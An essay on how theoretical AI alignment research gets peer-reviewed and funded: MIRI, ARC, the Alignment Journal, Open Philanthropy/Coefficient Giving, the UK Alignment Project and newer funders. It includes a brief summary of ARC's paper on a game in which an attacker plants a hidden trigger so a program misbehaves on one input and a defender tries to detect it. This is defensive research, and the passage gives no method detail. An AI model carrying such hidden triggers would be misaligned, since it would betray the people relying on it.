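Another paper on functional decision theory did get into a leading journal. Nate Soares and Benjamin Levinstein presented it at a philosophy workshop in March 2017 and published the revised version as *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020). They offer new counterexamples to the standard theories, including one in which, by the standards of causal decision theory, the best action looks worse than an alternative in every state of the world. They present their own theory as a solution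 to the problems with both standard theories.

So academic referees were willing to publish the theory. Perhaps the shorter paper made a better case or happened to get more favorable referees. Two papers are too few to tell which, particularly at journals that reject nearly all submissions.

Publication also didn't mean philosophers were convinced. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, a forum post, says that many people in the online community around MIRI have long taken the theory very seriously while academic decision theorists haven't, and that few of the academics have explained why in public. A funder who saw only their silence could have read it as contempt or as ignorance of the theory.

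### ARC's papers

ARC has had some success with conferences by turning parts of its agenda into problems that other researchers recognise. Its paper on hidden triggers describes a game in which an attacker secretly changes a program so that it misbehaves on one randomly chosen input, and a defender has to notice when that input arrives. The paper relates the defender's chances to how hard the program is to learn from examples. Theoretical computer scientists know that subject well, so they could check the proofs and tell whether the connection was new.

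In the paper on rare outputs, ARC's researchers tried to estimate how often a small language model would produce a particular word when the frequency was too low to measure by ordinary sampling. One method searched for inputs that made the word more likely, then corrected the estimate to account for the search. Another extrapolated from the model's internal activity, which is closer in spirit to ARC's larger plan. Both methods did better than ordinary sampling, and the search method did better than extrapolation. A referee could judge whether that comparison was fair.

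Referees could review both papers without judging whether ARC will ever explain a large trained network. ARC released its longest statement of its ideas about heuristic arguments as a preprint. David Matolcsi's objections, which came from inside ARC, concern the steps between results like those in the two papers and a safe AI system. A referee who sees one paper at a time would hardly notice those steps.

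An anonymous reviewer for the proceedings of a 2025 alignment conference commented on a paper related to ARC's agenda. ARC has conjectured, roughly, that when a system has a property too unlikely to be a coincidence, there is a short explanation for it. The paper identifies which random neural networks behave enough like random functions to make good test cases. The reviewer considered the mathematics "a fairly straightforward extension of known results", but useful. This helps a funder distinguish how useful a contribution is from how difficult it was.

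### Why so much work stayed outside journals

MIRI's defenders argued that if a nonprofit recreated the pressure to publish, its researchers might as well join a university. They gave Kosoy's draft on optimal predictors as an example of research that seemed useful but was unlikely to build relationships with academics. By Soares's count, MIRI still put out ten papers directly related to its technical agendas between January 2015 and March 2016.

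Suitable venues were also hard to find. The founders of a new alignment journal argue that traditional journals often lack knowledge of the problems behind the research, while machine learning conferences put too much weight on short-term performance. Secrecy kept other work from referees, including logical induction during the 2016 review and much of MIRI's research after 2018.

Publication was also too slow for a funder to wait for the referees before deciding on grants. *Cheating Death in Damascus* took more than three years to get from the workshop to the printed journal. In that time, Open Philanthropy renewed MIRI's funding three times, and it made its largest grant to MIRI three months before the paper appeared.

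These are good reasons not to judge researchers by counting their papers, as some of MIRI's critics wanted to do, but weaker reasons to avoid referees. Schwarz's list shows that an expert could have pointed the researchers to Fisher and Gauthier years earlier and told them which parts of their case persuaded only people who already agreed. They could have benefited from both without accepting Schwarz's view of rationality.

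Other donors were also worse off, because they had no independent record to consult. In 2016 a long-standing critic of MIRI bet $1,000 that Open Philanthropy's next review would not take a more favourable view of MIRI's research. He lost, and paid the money to MIRI at the winner's request. The two sides settled their argument about research quality by waiting for one funder's opinion, which in 2017 rested largely on one unpublished review.

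### Review by forum

Much of the detailed public criticism of this research appeared on internet forums instead. Anyone could comment within hours, authors often replied, and readers could follow the whole argument, all of which are rare in academic review.

The best discussions were technical. In one about logical induction, a participant pointed out that a logical inductor's probability that Fermat's last theorem is false has to approach zero. The probabilities it assigns to what would follow if the theorem were false then aren't guaranteed to make sense, because calculating them means dividing by a probability of zero. Schwarz found a similar difficulty in functional decision theory, where an agent has to suppose something mathematically false when it reasons about what would happen if its own decision procedure gave a different answer.

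The discussion under Schwarz's report was less orderly. One reader objected that some of his cases were impossible, because a perfect predictor would never blackmail someone who was going to refuse. Schwarz replied that he had meant a very reliable predictor, not a perfect one. Another reader told him about a reply that was apparently well regarded on the forum LessWrong, but Schwarz thought its author had misunderstood him. People can stop replying on a forum, whereas a journal editor could have asked each side to state the other's position correctly before going on.

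Coverage was also uneven. Famous authors and surprising claims attracted dozens of comments, while a long proof by a lesser-known author might get none from anyone able to check it. The founders of the new journal say that all but the most popular forum posts often lack deep expert review. A funder can therefore learn almost nothing from silence under a post, since experts may have found no mistakes or may never have read it.

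### The Alignment Journal

The Alignment Journal, announced in 2026, is an attempt to provide the missing referees. That October, *The Alignment Journal* (MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues, 2026) announced that the journal was open for submissions, after a period of inviting selected authors. By then its website listed a paper under review, about how to control AI agents that delegate decisions to one another. The founders hope to eventually publish papers about a month after submission.

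The journal's scope suits theoretical work. A paper should make a claim that would still matter if a particular AI model or benchmark disappeared, such as a theorem, a formal framework or a conceptual argument "precise enough to be wrong". The editors judge whether the paper is correct, whether it improves understanding of intelligent systems, and whether it is the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now. They don't require strict novelty.

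The founders plan to pay reviewers, because careful reading takes time and academics usually get nothing for it. Under one draft schedule, a reviewer would earn $100 plus $20 a page, and double that for an excellent review. They would also earn $100 for each week they finished ahead of a four-week deadline, and $300 for writing a public summary. An excellent review of a 20-page paper, delivered two weeks early with the summary, would earn $1,500. The founders consider about $3,000 per paper reasonable. They estimate that a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce, so good reviewing would add 1.5% to 6% to the cost.

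Under the plans, the journal will normally name the reviewers of accepted papers and publish a summary written by one of them for potential readers. The organisers tried this at the 2025 alignment conference. Daniel Herrmann reviewed a paper by Abram Demski on updateless decision theory, a relative of functional decision theory, and signed his summary. He praised Demski for making the idea of a fair decision problem more precise, but warned that the theorems rely on strong assumptions and that some readers might find the proofs "anticlimactic". He added that Demski had tailored the framework to one theory, which made it less useful for comparing that theory with its rivals.

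Schwarz had to break with his usual practice to give readers this kind of information about a rejected paper. Under the new system, readers would get it routinely, but only for papers the journal accepts.

AI tools may make part of the referees' job cheaper. AAAI, a large AI conference, gave all 22,977 submissions to its 2026 meeting an AI-written review, at less than $1 each. Survey participants rated these reviews above human ones on six of nine measures, especially for finding technical errors, but the AI reviews were weak at judging novelty and significance. The Alignment Journal lets reviewers use AI, and its founders expect to show them a specialised AI report only after they have submitted their own reviews. If AI-assisted review works, funders will be able to learn more easily whether a theorem is correct, though judging its importance will remain about as hard as before.

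### Could a funder use the journal's reviews?

The journal's editors will judge individual papers, which doesn't settle whether a funder should renew an agenda. They say they will normally reject an essay that sets out an agenda without a strong technical or conceptual contribution. Their test of value doesn't settle the funder's question either, because five people who work on the same problem could spend a decade sincerely calling each other's papers the most valuable thing to read, even if the problem turned out to be irrelevant to alignment.

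A series of reviews would be more useful to a funder than one review. If the reviewers of three successive papers all pointed to the same unrealistic assumption, the funder could ask what the researchers were doing to remove it. The journal also wants negative results, including impossibility theorems and attempts at formalisation that failed for a reason the authors can explain. Researchers seldom write these up because they gain little from it. A refereed account of why MIRI's private research stalled in 2020 might have helped the next funder more than another successful theorem.

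But the record will have gaps. In the 2025 trial, the organisers told reviewers to describe a paper's weaknesses but avoid an overall verdict. Authors who can't agree with the editors about a summary may withdraw the paper, and then readers see neither the paper nor the summary. The journal lists papers under review, so outsiders may be able to infer that it turned one down, but they won't necessarily learn why.

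The referees may also come from the circle that already advises the funders. Kosoy is one of the eight senior editors, who control the journal's scholarly decisions. Christiano is on the seven-member advisory board, which doesn't normally handle papers. SFF has funded Kosoy's research and given the journal some money, although another fund is paying for most of the journal's first year. None of this is improper, and a journal about alignment would be worse without people who understand the subject. But a funder shouldn't treat the journal's approval as fully independent of its own advisers' opinions.

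The founders have taken some precautions. The senior editors include Andrew Saxe, who studies the theory of learning in brains and machines at University College London, and Benjamin Van Roy, a reinforcement learning specialist at Stanford. Editors will usually invite at most one of the reviewers the authors suggest. Any researcher can volunteer to review a paper, and an adviser serving as ombudsman can hear complaints about the editors. When the founders published their plans, they had not settled the rules on conflicts of interest, which will matter a great deal in a field this small.

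Referees from outside that circle would be more independent, but like the academics in Open Philanthropy's 2016 review, they would not be asked about relevance. Experts can judge relevance if asked. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute used expert reviewers and a panel to choose 37 projects, including one by MIRI's Fallenstein, from nearly 300 applicants, according to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015).

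Before renewing a grant, a funder could ask the journal's referees the missing question, which is whether a paper's result made the whole agenda more likely to succeed. It could also ask what result would change their minds. Paying three reviewers for each of an agenda's five main papers another $500 each would cost $7,500, or 0.2% of MIRI's 2017 grant. The funder would need to choose some of the reviewers from outside the alignment community and give them enough background to answer.

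## Would more funders have changed the decisions?

If a funder consulted the new journal's referees before renewing a grant, the researchers would have to satisfy the referees as well as the funder. A second funder would give them somewhere else to apply after a refusal. Critics of the old arrangement often want both more review and more funders, but these changes would have opposite effects on an agenda's chances of survival.

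### An extra hurdle or an extra chance

The numbers in this example are invented. A sound agenda needs four renewals in a row, and its only funder grants each one with probability 0.8. It gets all four with probability 0.8⁴, or about 41%.

Now suppose three funders decide independently, and each can pay the whole bill. The agenda ends only if all three refuse at the same renewal, which has a probability of 0.2³, or 0.8%. It survives four renewals with probability 0.992⁴, or 97%. But if all three follow the same advisers, they refuse together, and the probability of survival falls back to 41%.

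The table adds some other arrangements and a weak agenda, which a funder renews with probability 0.3. The review panel approves each agenda with the same probability as a funder renews it.

| Arrangement | Sound agenda survives | Weak agenda survives |
|---|---|---|
| One funder | 41% | 1% |
| One funder, and a panel must also approve | 17% | Under 0.01% |
| Three independent funders | 97% | 19% |
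| Three funders who follow the same advisers at half of the renewals | 64% | 5% |
| Three independent funders who all require the same panel's approval | 40% | 0.2% |
| Three funders who each pay a third, so that all must agree | 7% | Under 0.01% |

The panel gets rid of almost every weak agenda, but it also ends more than half of the sound ones that would otherwise have survived. Competition between funders lets more agendas of both kinds survive. With one funder, a sound agenda is about 50 times as likely to survive as a weak one, and with three it is only about 5 times as likely. The field becomes more lenient even if each funder applies a strict test.

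The fifth row shows the risk of every funder trusting the same review. If all the funders came to rely on the Alignment Journal's referees, a sound agenda would have about the same chance as it had with one funder.

The last row matters because a rival funder may be too small to take over. Open Philanthropy's 2020 grant to MIRI averaged $3.85 million a year. The LTFF spent only about $5 million on AI safety in 2022, by one estimate in the discussion of *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now*. It could have funded a single researcher who lost a grant, but replacing MIRI's grant would have used about three-quarters of that $5 million.

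### How concentrated was the money?

By the same estimate, Open Philanthropy spent more than $70 million on AI safety in 2022, about 14 times as much as the LTFF. Much of the LTFF's money also came from Open Philanthropy, so other donors provided only about $2 million to $3 million of the fund's spending.

The field briefly had another large funder, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which gave generously and set a low bar for grants before it collapsed in late 2022. It left some promised grants unpaid, and some groups were afraid to spend what they had received in case they had to return it. One participant in the discussion thought that FTX's money had made the field grow quickly, leaving the remaining funders with far more applicants than they could support. The same person recalled that Open Philanthropy raised its bar because less money was available. A shortage of money can therefore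 lead several funders to refuse applicants at the same time, even if they share no advisers.

Late in 2024, someone counted $28 million in technical safety grants for that year in Open Philanthropy's public database. Evaluations and benchmarks, which measure what AI systems can do, accounted for 68% of it, mostly because of one call for proposals. That left about $9 million for everything else, including theory, which was about 80% less than in 2022. An Open Philanthropy staff member replied that the year wasn't over and that some approved grants weren't on the website yet. The full-year figure was $46 million, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

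The count shows how much one funder's choices can matter. When one organisation supplies most of a field's money, its staff can change what the field works on by deciding which proposals to invite.

Spending has grown greatly since then. The first row of the next table comes from the CEO's letter, and the second from Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). The third is a calculation from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a survey of funders by an online grants platform.

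| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety research | $46 million | $157 million | Not available |
| Technical safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168 million | $351 million | Over $1 billion expected |
| Share of the AI safety money in Manifund's survey | Not available | 72% | 54% expected |

The shares are rough because the 2026 amounts are forecasts, some money appears under two funders, and the survey covers policy work as well as research.

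A standard way to measure concentration is to square each funder's share, add the squares and divide 1 by the total. Three funders of equal size would give 3. Manifund's figures give about 1.9 for 2025 and 3.0 for 2026, so by size alone the field now resembles one with three equal funders. But much of the new money may never be available to theorists. The OpenAI Foundation is the second-largest funder in the 2026 forecast, at $250 million. At the start of November it had no way for AI safety researchers to apply and had not published a list of its grants in this area.

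### The shortage of grantmakers

Open Philanthropy blamed its low technical spending largely on a shortage of staff. When a critic guessed that it had perhaps one full-time grantmaker for the subject, Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants there, agreed that the work had been "too bottlenecked" by the capacity to assess grants, partly because technical grantmakers were hard to hire. He added that when his team looked for opportunities it might be missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects ready for funding.

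A shortage of grantmakers is particularly bad for theory, which takes a long time to assess. Coefficient Giving made more than 200 technical safety grants in 2025. If its staff had spent as long assessing each one as Daniel Dewey spent on MIRI's agenda, it would have taken ten people a year.

The funder's solution was an open call, one of the things its philosopher critic had asked for in 2018. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered about $40 million for work in 21 research areas. Applicants began with a 300-word summary, and those seeking a small grant might then need only to send more information and have a short video call. The staff drew up the list of areas with their technical advisers and admitted that it was biased towards subjects the people judging the applications already knew.

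That bias favoured some theoretical agendas over others. One of the funder's favourite topics was estimating the probability of rare misbehaviour from a network's internal structure, which is very close to ARC's research. The funder also invited theoretical work on why trained models generalise well or badly. But it set a high bar for conceptual research on AI risk and for entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence, and it wanted projects to study language models or produce insights that might transfer to them. A proposal in the style of MIRI's agent foundations would therefore have had difficulty getting funded.

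Coefficient Giving explains that by September 2026 its typical grant needed active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. It approved a first $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman's institute, which aims to interest leading mathematicians in AI safety, 12 days after first speaking with him. Because grants need fewer approvals, an agenda that one grantmaker likes now has a better chance of funding. The change doesn't help an agenda that nobody on the staff has time to understand, and Coefficient Giving says that staff time is still the main limit on what it can do.

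### What does a refusal tell other funders?

In late 2024 a member of Open Philanthropy's AI governance staff warned outsiders not to infer its reasons from a refusal alone. The staff member said most of the guesses they had heard were wrong. Open Philanthropy often declined work it considered good, either because it was the wrong funder or because it had other priorities that quarter. Good Ventures, its main donor, also had its own preferences.

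This is a fair warning about motives, but a refusal can still be evidence about quality. If a funder turns down 80% of strong new applicants and 95% of weak ones, a refusal should lower another funder's odds that the applicant is strong by about a sixth (0.80/0.95 ≈ 0.84). If the same funder drops 10% of its strong grantees and 40% of its weak ones, losing a grant should lower those odds by three-quarters (0.10/0.40 = 0.25).

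A group that loses its main funder has a harder time raising money than one that never had that funder, because other funders can reasonably take the loss as a bad sign. They are least likely to decide independently at a renewal, when the researchers most need them to. Open Philanthropy could have reduced the problem by publishing even a one-line reason for its refusal. Other funders could then ignore the refusal if the reason was "our priorities changed", or check the claim if it was "the main theorem doesn't apply to real systems".

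Open Philanthropy sometimes made exit grants to organisations it was about to stop funding, which gave them time to look for other funders. It also advised more than 20 other donors, and the staff member said these donors had supported some organisations Good Ventures had recently left. The donors rejected most of its recommendations, which suggests that they were fairly independent. A critic thought Good Ventures still provided more than 90% of the money Open Philanthropy influenced, but the staff member disputed this, at least for AI governance. In 2025 other donors provided over $200 million of the more than $1 billion that Coefficient Giving directed to all causes.

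### The British government's Alignment Project

In July 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, launched a fund for alignment research called the Alignment Project. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the fund received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and paid for 60, from a budget of £27 million (about $36 million).

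Its procedure, which UK AISI's *How to apply* sets out, is closer to panel review than anything the older funders used for theory:

1. Applicants send a short proposal. Assessors judge its relevance, feasibility, originality and practical use, and whether the team is likely to deliver.
2. Each shortlisted team spends four weeks improving its plan with a "research sponsor".
3. A panel that doesn't include the sponsors assesses the full application. Each organisation contributing money may also score it by its own criteria.
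4. Successful teams normally receive their money monthly in arrears, after reporting on milestones, and submit a final evaluation when the project ends.

The third step separates the people who helped with a proposal from those who judge it. Open Philanthropy had no such separation when it reviewed logical induction in 2016. The fourth step gives the funder a regular chance to stop funding the work, unlike MIRI's three-year grant. Milestones suit some theoretical work badly, though, because researchers can't promise to prove a theorem by a set date.

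The fund has paid for a good deal of theory. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying how rules, incentives and control over information could keep AI systems in check, including when a system should deliberately forget information. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are working on a training method whose outcomes follow a known probability distribution, which might make it possible to predict what kind of model the training will produce. These projects apply established economics and physics to alignment and don't much resemble agent foundations. Reviewers from those two disciplines can therefore judge much of the work.

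Judging by UK AISI's list of expert advisers, the people who guide the fund are mostly independent of the older circle. Five of the seven are professors, including the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and the machine learning researcher Zico Kolter, and another is a visiting researcher at Google DeepMind. The seventh is Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, a safety laboratory that Coefficient Giving is supporting with more than $70 million over two years. A new circle can also have conflicts of interest. Yoshua Bengio, one of the professors, founded LawZero, which won a grant. The advisers guide the fund's overall direction, though AISI doesn't say that they choose the projects.

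The choice of topics depends more on the people running the fund. AISI says in *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* that it chose areas it thought the AI safety community underrated. It also acknowledges that its more detailed questions reflected what its teams and collaborators had worked on, so many of those questions concerned debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge. Open Philanthropy admitted to the same bias in its call, but having two funders that overlook different things is still better than having one.

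Some of the money comes from companies whose systems the research is meant to make safer. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and said in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that it wanted to support conceptual approaches outside the leading companies. Anthropic and Microsoft also contributed.

AISI used a lighter procedure for its larger pool of applicants than it had for an earlier programme on protecting society's critical systems from AI. Two public research bodies led the earlier competition, and AISI says more than 150 external reviewers helped shortlist 82 of over 300 applications. A separate panel chose 20. So conventional peer review was possible, but it took more than seven reviewers for every grant awarded, and alignment theory has far fewer qualified reviewers available.

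The fund's greatest weakness as a second chance is that it may not be open at the next renewal. AISI had planned to reopen applications in summer 2026, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says AISI is unlikely to run a similar programme that year. In the invented example, adding a permanent second funder raises the chance of surviving four renewals from 41% to 85%, but adding one that is available for only one of the four raises it to 49%.

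The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), another British public body, has its own programme, Safeguarded AI, for mathematical methods of guaranteeing that AI systems behave safely. It also contributes to the Alignment Project. An applicant who approaches both programmes is still asking two organisations, but those organisations have some familiarity with each other's judgement.

### Other money for theory in 2026

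Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, and some of his colleagues from the team that ran the Alignment Project have left government to found a nonprofit called Resolution with researchers from Timaeus, a group that applies a branch of learning theory to alignment. They plan to employ 40 to 80 people within two years. Resolution's research interests include heuristic arguments and agent foundations, so a much larger organization may soon work on the subjects that MIRI and ARC pursued.

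Coefficient Giving is paying for all of Resolution's work at first. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that $108 million is guaranteed and the other $52 million depends on hiring and on how much computing power Resolution needs. The published conditions don't mention research results. The grant is about eleven times the combined value of the four awards to MIRI between 2016 and 2020. It was confirmed six weeks after the two organisations' first conversation. Resolution will give a little of the money to outside researchers. That would give people Coefficient Giving has turned down a second set of judges, but the money would still come from Coefficient Giving.

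| Source of money | Amount | Who chooses | Connection to the older funders and researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | £27 million in its first round | Expert reviewers, a moderation board and the contributing organisations | Mostly academic advisers |
| SFF's 2026 main round | $63 million recommended | Twelve part-time recommenders | Dustin Moskovitz funds 46% |
| Lightcone Commons | About $45 million expected in its first round | Fifteen part-time evaluators | Evaluators include Yudkowsky and Soares |
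| Resolution's grants to others | A small part of $160 million | Resolution | Coefficient Giving is its only funder |
| AI Forge | About $1.5 million per award | Two US agencies, DARPA and the NSF | Open only to US universities |

SFF has become larger but less separate from Coefficient Giving. Until 2026 Jaan Tallinn was SFF's only donor in these rounds. Manifund reports that Moskovitz, whose fortune also supplies most of Coefficient Giving's money, is paying $29 million of the latest round. SFF's recommenders still make their own choices, so two groups now decide which researchers get Moskovitz's money. If one group misjudges an agenda, the other could still fund it, but a change in Moskovitz's plans could affect both.

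Lightcone Commons is independent in a different way. Its evaluators include Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who all worked on MIRI's agenda. They clearly don't get their opinions from the advisers who doubted MIRI in 2016, so they might well fund a theorist whom Coefficient Giving had refused. But they are also more likely than most people to share the theorist's assumptions. A rival funder of this kind makes an unusual agenda more likely to survive without making the decision much better informed.

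There are also smaller funders. ILIAD supports foundational alignment research, including by people outside universities, but doesn't publish the size of its grants. The Corrigibility Research Fund supports work on AI systems that accept correction from humans. In its first round, it gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants, or about $16,500 each, which is enough to support one person for a few months.

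One participant in the 2023 discussion of alignment funding would have preferred no money to public money, because he thought a large amount of government funding would attract people whose projects were about alignment in name only. They would soon outnumber everyone else and decide what counted as good work. An opponent answered that even a wasteful system produces more than a few hundred perfectly coordinated hobbyists. The Alignment Project has been too small to test either prediction, and people who understood alignment ran it. But his concern also applies to private donors, now that Coefficient Giving expects to spend about six times as much in 2026 as it did in 2024.

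### Did one funder rescue what another refused?

There is no well-documented case of a theoretical agenda that one funder rejected on its merits and another kept going. Such cases may have occurred without a public record, because funders rarely announce rejections and researchers who need money have little reason to publicize them.

Natural abstractions came close to being a test case in 2026. The LTFF, which had funded John Wentworth's work, closed in August. On 3 October SFF withdrew its latest recommendation for him because of public statements that it called objectionable and contrary to its values, though he had already received an early speculation grant. He lost both sources of support within about two months, for reasons unrelated to his theorems. The LTFF's successor and Lightcone Commons both accept applications from individuals, but it is too soon to know whether either will support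 him.

Kosoy has several funders, so she is better protected if one of them refuses a grant. MIRI became more vulnerable as Open Philanthropy's share of its budget grew. It could have survived a refusal in 2016, but by 2020 few other funders could have replaced Open Philanthropy's money.

An equally large rival funder might have made Open Philanthropy stricter. Open Philanthropy supported MIRI in 2016 partly because traditional funders were unlikely to. A funder that knows its refusal will close a research team has a strong incentive to give the team another year, and that incentive weakens if another funder can step in. With a rival in 2019, Open Philanthropy could have insisted on the new evidence it had asked for in 2016 without putting the whole agenda at risk. The rival might also have paid for its own review of logical induction, making MIRI's income depend less on one anonymous reader.

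A rival funder might equally have copied Open Philanthropy, whose grants many people already took as a mark of quality. It would not have changed MIRI's decision to close its agent foundations team in 2024, though it could have paid the researchers to continue elsewhere.
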